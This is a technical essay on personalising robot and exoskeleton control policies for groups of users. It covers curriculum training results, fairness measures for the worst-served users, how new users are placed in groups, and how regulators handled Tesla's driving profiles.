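1. It runs each stored policy briefly and scores the motion with every user's reward model. The result is a percentile, the share of recorded segments that the user's model scores no higher.
2. For each user, it finds the stored policy with the highest percentile. Among users whose best percentile is at least 60, it selects the one with the lowest.
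3. Starting from that user's best policy, it trains for 400,000 steps on the user's reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the start. It stores the result and returns to step 1.
4. It stops when every user has a policy at the 90th percentile or above, or when the training budget runs out. Each user then gets the stored policy that their own reward model scores highest.

Satisfaction at a target speed of 5 fell from 0.445 with CurriPO to 0.128 when Kim and Choi trained on the same intermediate rewards in random order. The table shows the results for 100 users with error-free labels. In each column, "best other" is the highest score among five alternative methods.

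| Robot and preference | Mean, best other | Mean, CurriPO | Worst user, best other | Worst user, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.075 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.318 | 0.415 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.145 | 0.280 | 0.019 | 0.077 |

Across 16 tests, with 12 or 100 users and with or without label errors, CurriPO reached 1.2 to 2.1 times the mean satisfaction of the strongest alternative. For 100 users, it trained in 1.6 hours, while the others took 22 to 48. It also had the best result for the worst-served user in 15 of the 16 tests, although a satisfaction of 0.055 is still very low.

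CurriPO makes it harder to keep the list of policies short. It stores the policy from every stage, up to 24 within its budget, and a maker would have to validate each one that may end up serving a user. The maker could instead run CurriPO on a few group rewards and discard the intermediate policies, but Kim and Choi didn't test this. CurriPO also requires training in a simulator, whereas PREC learns from stored motion, so a maker using PREC may need more varied recordings before any training order can help.

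### What the averages hide

Kim and colleagues' egalitarian measure averages the satisfaction of the nine worst-served of their 30 users, so it can hide one badly served person. Suppose 29 users have a satisfaction of 0.8 and one has 0.01. Utilitarian welfare is 0.774, egalitarian welfare is 0.712 and Nash welfare is 0.691. None of these numbers looks alarming. The egalitarian measure can even rise while the worst-served person loses. In another group, if eight of the nine gain 0.05 each and the ninth loses 0.3, it goes up by 0.011. In a product with 10,000 users, the bottom 30% is 3,000 people, so one person hardly affects the mean.

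The published results for Ant suggest that some users fared badly even with PREC, which had a utilitarian welfare of 0.468 but an egalitarian welfare of 0.165. If nine users averaged 0.165, the other 21 averaged 0.598, and Nash welfare could be at most 0.406. But Kim and colleagues report 0.427, so either at least one figure is wrong or the egalitarian figure covers fewer than nine users. A list of all 30 users' satisfaction would show which explanation is right.

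Research on language models has produced measures that keep large groups from hiding poor results in small ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts real users into a few large groups and a long tail of small ones, then calculates accuracy for each group and averages the results. If a model predicts 80% of choices for a group of 27 and 50% for a group of three, the average over users is 77%, but the average over groups is 65%. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, which is 30 points in this example. Both measures reveal poor results for a small group that the maker has already identified, but they miss a person who has been sorted into the wrong group.

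### Checks on individual users

To find such people, the maker has to look at each user's satisfaction with the finished policy. A simple measure is the share of walks that a wearer calls good, but small samples produce false alarms. If 30 wearers would each call 80% of walks good in the long run, and each does 20 walks, there is a 62% chance that at least one will call 12 or fewer good. The maker should therefore retest anyone who scores low, using new walks.

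A low score can also come from a strict user who would reject most walks under any policy. Letting the user try the other groups' policies helps show whether their own group's policy is the problem. The gain from switching is the user's satisfaction with the best of those policies minus their satisfaction with their own. If the gain is clear, the maker can switch the user to the better policy without training or validating anything new.

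A user's distance from the group's centre shows how typical their preferences are. Researchers with scripted users can calculate it from the true weights. A maker with real users can approximate it by testing the group's head on labels from that user that it wasn't trained on. The approximation is the average penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the head gave to the label the user chose. Always predicting one half gives a penalty of 0.69, so a head that does no better has learned nothing useful about that user.

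Together, the checks suggest a cause for low satisfaction:

| Likely cause | Distance from the centre | Gain from switching | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare preference | Large | Small | Few users with similar preferences |
| Edge of a group | Large | Small | Similar users in the neighbouring group |
| Wrong group | Large | Large | Another head predicts the user's labels better |
| Hard-to-train reward | Often small | Usually small | The group's head predicts the user's labels well |

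Letting users switch policies is the easiest fix, but it may not help much. Kim and Choi let users of the five other methods choose any policy that their method had trained. Average satisfaction changed by between −0.009 and +0.053, because none of the available policies suited the users who were hardest to serve.

### Training for the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation to learn a reward model for each group, then train a single policy to maximise the worst-off group's reward rather than the mean across groups. A robot maker could do the same within each of its groups, treating the members who differ most as subgroups.

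This requires a good reward model for the worst-off subgroup, which may have given very few labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. In a population of 30 that would be six people, although the threshold for a robot could be quite different. Their method learns features from everyone's answers and only a short list of weights for each subgroup, much like the basis rewards other researchers use for personalisation. It improved win rates by up to 20% over the original method.

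Data from real people give an idea of what a group gives up by optimizing for its worst-off member. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 Americans to choose between answers a language model might give, and estimated how much weight each person puts on safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They then calculated how well small menus of imaginary models, each devoted to one value, would serve these people. They measured this by regret, which is how much less a person gets from the menu than from their ideal model.

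| Models on the menu | Objective | Mean regret | Regret of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lowest mean | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| 2 | Best for the worst-off group | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| 3 | Lowest mean | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| 3 | Best for the worst-off group | 0.045 | 0.093 |

With three models, accepting 0.013 more regret on average cuts the worst-off group's regret by 0.122. The menu with the lowest average regret leaves out equity, which only 7.6% of people put first, but those people care about it strongly. With four models, minimizing average regret no longer conflicts with minimizing the worst-off group's regret. These results are calculated from stated choices, and no one used the models, but the trade-off is good enough that a robot maker should calculate its own.

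### Deciding who is entitled to a policy

The maker can also account for fairness when forming the groups. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) minimises the larger of two populations' average distances from the centres, instead of the overall average. This could stop stroke patients from getting a worse fit than spinal-cord patients. But the maker has to name the populations in advance, so the method doesn't protect people with a taste nobody anticipated.

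*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) doesn't require the groups to be named. With n users and K policies, any n/K users are entitled to a policy of their own if there is one they would all prefer to what they have. The version in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) lets the maker require a minimum improvement. If the required factor is 1.5, a user who is 0.3 from their current policy counts as preferring a new one only if it is less than 0.2 away.

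With 30 users and three policies, a group needs ten people to claim a policy. Three people with a rare preference could claim one only if there were at least ten policies. The rule ignores lone outliers by design, and in some cases every grouping that satisfies it serves users far worse on average than the best grouping does.

*Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (2023) describes a related rule that can be used to check individual users. For each user, the maker measures the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains n/K users. The user's policy should be no more than twice that radius away, which is always achievable. For example, if n/K is 10 and a wearer's ten nearest users, counting the wearer, are within 0.1, the wearer's policy should be within 0.2. However, an outlier has a large radius, so even a distant policy passes the check.

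Ignoring outliers can be the right decision. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five target speeds, 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, where a policy succeeds if it is within 1 of the target. With two policies, K-means would produce speeds of 16 and 100, which satisfy only the outlier, while speeds of 11 and 21 would satisfy the other four. The paper's method therefore tries to cover as many targets as possible within a fixed tolerance and leaves the rest uncovered, which also shows the maker exactly which users still need help. On simulated robots, it did better than 11 other methods.

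A maker can help these users by reserving a policy for them. In *PAFO* (2026), a method for language models, training starts with a reward model based on everyone's data and continues on the minority's data alone, so the minority's model doesn't have to learn everything from a few labels. The maker still has to identify the minority and validate another policy. At the $500,000 per policy and $10 per point of satisfaction assumed earlier, a policy for 1,000 people pays for itself only if it raises their satisfaction by more than 50 points out of 100. A policy for 333 people can't pay for itself, so a maker would reserve one only out of fairness or because someone requires it.

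### A safe default

An option that takes fewer resources is to use one cautious policy for everyone the group policies serve badly, like the steady policy in the example with five exoskeleton users. The population policy is another candidate because it did well for the worst-off users on Hopper when there were few labels, but it would still need its own safety tests.

If the maker is limited to three policies, using one as a default leaves two for the groups. If preferences are evenly spread and satisfaction falls to zero when a policy is half the range away from what the user prefers, having two group policies instead of three lowers average satisfaction from 83 to 75, not counting anyone who prefers the default. The default also limits how badly anyone is served, but it doesn't give people with rare preferences what they want.

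### Comparing policies before choosing a welfare measure

All these remedies require a decision about how much the average user should give up for the worst-off. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets decision-makers see the options before they choose. It finds a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p-mean with p up to 1. These welfare measures range from the worst-off user's satisfaction to the average satisfaction of all users.

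The method starts with a strongly negative p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for the highest p at which that policy is still guaranteed to achieve a share α of the best possible welfare, adds the best policy for that p, and continues until it reaches 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. The number of people affected doesn't enter into it. In practice, very few policies were enough. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved at least 71% of the best possible welfare for every p tested, two achieved 90% and four achieved 99.8%. For a health programme in India that decides which mothers to telephone, two policies achieved 98%. A simulated taxi needed three to reach 97%.

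Each policy in such a portfolio serves the whole population, and the decision-maker, not the users, picks one. A robot maker could run the same search over complete sets of group policies. One set might give the highest mean satisfaction, while another might have a mean a few points lower but serve the worst-served wearers better. The maker could show both sets to patients and clinicians, with every test user's satisfaction listed, and pay to validate only the set they choose.

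## Placing new users and changing the groups after approval

Most people who buy an approved robot will not have helped train it. The maker has to assign each of them one of the K existing policies using less feedback than the original users gave, because few people want to label 50 walks before taking an exoskeleton home.

PREC's sorting step could place a new user without modification. The reward heads stay fixed, the newcomer labels some segments, and the same formula gives the probability that they belong to each group. But Kim and colleagues measured welfare only for the 30 scripted users whose labels had trained the heads, so their results don't show how well the policies would suit anyone else.

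### Asking a few questions

Suppose there are two equally likely groups, A and B, and some telling segments that members of A call good with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.2. Each "good" multiplies the odds of A by four, and each "bad" divides them by four. On a logarithmic scale, every answer moves the odds by ln 4, or 1.39, and 99% confidence requires ln 99, or 4.60. A member of A moves up 80% of the time and down 20%, so the average step is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83. The number of answers needed is about

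4.60 / 0.83 ≈ 5.5

or 6 in round numbers. (The exact average is 6.6, because a lead of three answers gives only 98.5% confidence and the newcomer needs a lead of four.) A questionnaire of fixed length would need 13 questions to place 99% of people correctly, so it pays to stop as soon as the answers are clear.

If only a quarter of segments clearly separate the groups and both groups answer the rest alike, placing a user with random questions requires four times as many answers, about 22 by the same estimate. Segments that separate the groups only slightly are of little use. If members of A call a segment good 90% of the time and members of B 80%, reaching 99% confidence would take more than 100 such labels. The maker should therefore search its recordings in advance for the segments on which the heads disagree most.

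That is harder with an exoskeleton, because the wearer has to feel the walk and the device should produce only motion that an approved policy allows. The maker would have to find situations in which the approved policies behave differently, perhaps a slope or a sudden stop, and have the new user try them.

The starting odds matter when groups differ in size. If 90% of users belong to A and the maker sets the starting odds to match, a lead of two answers is enough to place someone in A, but placing someone in B takes a lead of five. About 6% of B's members would then end up in A by chance, compared with 0.1% of A's members in B. The overall error is still below 1%, so the maker might never notice the difference. Starting from equal odds means asking members of A about three more questions, but the error is then 0.4% for both groups.

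A newcomer's answers can also be used to build a personal reward. Kalra and colleagues use them to weight a set of shared directions of preference. Their method accepts any number of answers, whereas VPL needs a fixed number. The method then trains a new policy on the personal reward. Nobody has approved that policy, so an exoskeleton wearer would have to wait until it was validated.

### Watching the user at work

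Some users reveal their group by what they do. Nikolaidis and colleagues, whose clustering study found two types of worker, give the robot a belief b(y), which is the probability that its partner is of type y. After each observation, the robot updates it:

b′(y′) = η × O × (sum over y of Tₓ × T_y × b(y))

O is the probability of the observation if the person is of type y′, Tₓ is the probability that the task has moved to the step the robot now sees, and T_y is the probability that a person of type y has become type y′. The constant η makes the new beliefs add up to 1. If people never change type and the task advances the same way for everyone, the update just multiplies each belief by O, as the calculation with labels does.

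The researchers demonstrated this on their box-refinishing task, in which the robot must present the side the person wants to refinish first. The robot tracks the person's hand with a motion-capture system. In the run they describe, the person first moves to the right, and the robot's belief in "right first" rises, but it keeps the box still. The person then walks to the left. Once the robot's confidence is high enough, it moves the box to the left and rotates it.

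The robot decides whether to wait by planning for the highest expected reward, given what it doesn't yet know. Suppose that turning the box the wrong way wastes 10 seconds, and that waiting one second would reveal the right way. If the robot is 75% certain, moving at once wastes 2.5 seconds on average, so it should wait. At 95% certainty, the average loss falls to half a second, so it should move.

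A single run doesn't show how often the robot guesses correctly, and the researchers set the link between hand positions and types manually. Their drilling task is better evidence about new users. They left out each of the 18 people in turn, learned the types and rewards from the other 17, and used three demonstrations from the missing person to assign them to a type. They then simulated people who placed their screws in increasingly unfamiliar orders. The robot that used the group's reward continued to perform well, while one that had learned only from the person's own demonstrations got worse, presumably because other members of the group had shown what to do in situations that the person's three demonstrations didn't cover.

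Placing new users in a group by observing them takes none of their time, but it only works if their behaviour reveals what they want from the robot. An exoskeleton wearer who turns down the power may prefer a gentler policy, or may have a sore hip that day.

### Choosing from a menu

The simplest method is to let users choose. If a wearer tries two policies back to back and prefers the right one 80% of the time, the arithmetic is the same as for telling segments. Placing the wearer takes six or seven comparisons, or about 13 walks, which last about 26 minutes at two minutes each.

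Tesla offers a short menu of this kind in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car while the driver supervises. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026) lists the five American profiles, from most cautious to most aggressive: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, Sloth drives more slowly than Chill and chooses lanes more conservatively, while Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. The car's speed also depends on other factors, including the speed limit and the surrounding traffic.

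Tesla drivers pick a driving profile themselves. There is no evidence that Tesla learned the profiles from groups of users, and it isn't clear whether each is a separate policy or a setting of one network. The profiles are still a useful example because regulators have had to deal with driving styles that users can choose on public roads.

A menu also lets people choose policies that are bad for others. An exoskeleton wearer who picks a policy that is too fast mostly endangers themselves, but a driver who picks Mad Max can also endanger other road users, who have no say in the choice.

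### What regulators did about single profiles

The first case predates Mad Max in FSD. In October 2020 Tesla introduced a "rolling stop", which let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. Tesla's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for this, including that the driver had enabled the feature in the profile settings. The Drive reported that the feature came with the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles.

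Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. It covered 53,822 cars, though Tesla knew of no crashes. Tesla disabled the rolling stop with a wireless software update, and owners had to do nothing else.

Tesla first used the name Mad Max in 2018, for a mode that came before FSD, and revived it in October 2025. Reports soon followed of cars speeding and rolling through stop signs in this mode, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, reported on 24 October that NHTSA was asking Tesla for information about the mode. The agency added that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

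NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD, including 14 crashes. By December it had 80 reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Tesla for dozens of details about each incident, including the software version and whether the driver had bought FSD or was on a free trial, but not which profile was on. Tesla missed the deadline of 19 January 2026, and Electrek reported that the agency gave it more time again in February. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* still described Mad Max as part of the American version in October 2026.

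Unless the incident record includes the profile, investigators can't tell whether Mad Max breaks the law more often than Chill. A robot maker should store the name of the active policy with every incident. Otherwise, when something goes wrong, it loses much of the benefit of having separate policies.

Europe requires approval before a system reaches the road, while American makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them in use. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, cites this as one reason the European and American versions of Tesla's FSD aren't comparable. It approved the European version for the Netherlands after testing it for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions over 1,000 test runs, and monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones.

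The European version has no Sloth or Mad Max. A Tesla representative told CleanTechnica that the car drives somewhere between Chill and Standard. InsideEVs reports that drivers instead set a maximum speed and an offset, which is how far the car may exceed the speed limit. The offset soon became the main point of dispute. In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the EU to reject two speed-related functions, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Germany backed EU-wide approval in October with a cap of 10% over the limit. In November RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that reduced the cap from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). EU member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

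In all these disputes, critics and regulators could point to one profile, function or limit, and Tesla could change it without withdrawing the whole system. A named group policy would give a robot maker the same advantage. If the quick policy for an exoskeleton caused stumbles, a regulator could ask about it, and the maker could correct or withdraw it while users in other groups kept theirs. That would be much harder with a learned code for each user, because there's no obvious way to tell which codes are affected. But a bounded setting such as the speed offset is about as easy to regulate as a named profile, so this argument supports choices that people can identify, whether or not they are groups.

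When the maker withdraws a policy, that policy's users need another. Suppose preferences are evenly spread, the maker offers five evenly spaced settings, and a user's satisfaction falls linearly from 100 at their preferred setting to zero at half the range away. If the maker withdraws the middle setting, the average satisfaction of its users falls from 90 to 70. If the maker withdraws an end setting instead, the average for that setting's users falls to 60. The maker should work out each user's second-best policy in advance.

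### Moving a user or changing a policy

People's preferences change as they recover, age or get used to a device. The maker can respond by moving a user to another approved policy without changing any of the policies. Or it can refit the group's reward head to newer labels and use it to train a policy. The result is a new policy, even if it keeps the old name, and the maker has to validate it through a new submission or under a change control plan.

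Moving a user to another policy carries some risk. If a policy's trials included only people with spinal cord injuries, they provide little evidence about how it will work for a stroke patient. Software that moves users automatically is also part of the device, so the maker has to validate it once. It would be sensible to switch policies only while the wearer is standing still, since a switch in mid-stride could produce motion that neither policy's tests covered.

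The maker also has to notice when a wearer's preference changes. A wearer on the steady policy never feels the quick one, so labels from daily use may not show that they would now prefer it. The maker can find this out by occasionally having the wearer try another approved policy.

Old labels can also hide a change in a user's group. If someone's answers once gave A a lead of 30, it takes 30 contrary answers to return to even odds. The T_y term in Nikolaidis and colleagues' update can fix this by allowing for a switch between one answer and the next. If the maker assumes a 1% chance of a switch, the probability of A never rises above 99.7%, and three contrary answers in a row are enough to make B more likely. But a user who still belongs to A has a 27% chance of giving three such answers in a row at some point in 50 answers, so the maker should ask more questions before moving anyone.

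### Signs that a user has drifted or fits no group

The confidence figure won't reveal a user who fits neither group. Someone who calls half of the telling segments good will still reach a lead of four for one group or the other, after 16 answers on average, and the formula will report more than 99% confidence. The slow progress is a warning, but the average penalty, −ln p, is a clearer one. On segments that favour A, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected penalties are:

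| User | Penalty with head A | Penalty with head B |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to A | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Has drifted from A to B | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Fits neither | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For the last user, both heads do worse than guessing, which gives 0.69.

A regular check could use 20 telling segments and raise an alarm if the user's answers agree with their group on 12 or fewer. This would catch nearly everyone who had moved to the other group and 87% of those who fit neither. It would raise a false alarm for 3.2% of users whose preferences hadn't changed, or about 320 people in a population of 10,000. Repeating the check with new segments for everyone who triggers an alarm would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but it would catch only 75% of those who fit neither group.

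What to do next depends on the pattern:

| Sign | Likely explanation | Response | New policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another head predicts recent labels better, over several days | The user has drifted | Let the user try that group's policy, and move them if they prefer it | No |
| The better head changes with the time of day or the terrain | Preferences depend on conditions | Offer both policies as modes | No |
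| "Good" labels become rarer on every kind of walk | A fault, a poor fit, pain or a stricter user | Check the device and the wearer first | No |
| No head predicts the labels well | The user fits no group | Use the safest acceptable policy and collect more labels | Not yet |
| Many members of one group change in the same way | The group has drifted | Refit its reward head | Yes |
| Many unplaced users give similar labels | A missing group | Train a policy for them if there are enough | Yes |

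Whether there are enough unplaced users to justify a policy for them depends partly on cost. At the prices assumed earlier, a policy for 2,500 unplaced users breaks even if each of them gains 20 points.

### Refitting one group without disturbing the others

In PREC, every head learns a little from every user because of the leak, so another ordinary round of training on new labels changes all K heads, even if the maker meant to change fewer. If the maker then retrains the policies, it has K new policies to validate. To replace only one policy, it has to freeze the other heads and keep their existing policies. It should also keep the encoder fixed, because the frozen heads won't work with a new encoder's output.

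A refitted policy may be worse for some members of its group. If 70% of the members have come to prefer a gentler push, the other 30% may lose a policy they liked. The maker can let them keep the old version, which is already approved, but must then maintain one more policy. Or it can check whether a neighbouring group's policy suits them.

Before replacing a policy, the maker should test the new one against it on current members, which takes 712 walks if the share of walks they call good rises from 60% to 70%. Moving dissatisfied members to another approved policy takes a few walks each, so the maker should normally try that first and refit only if no approved policy suits them.
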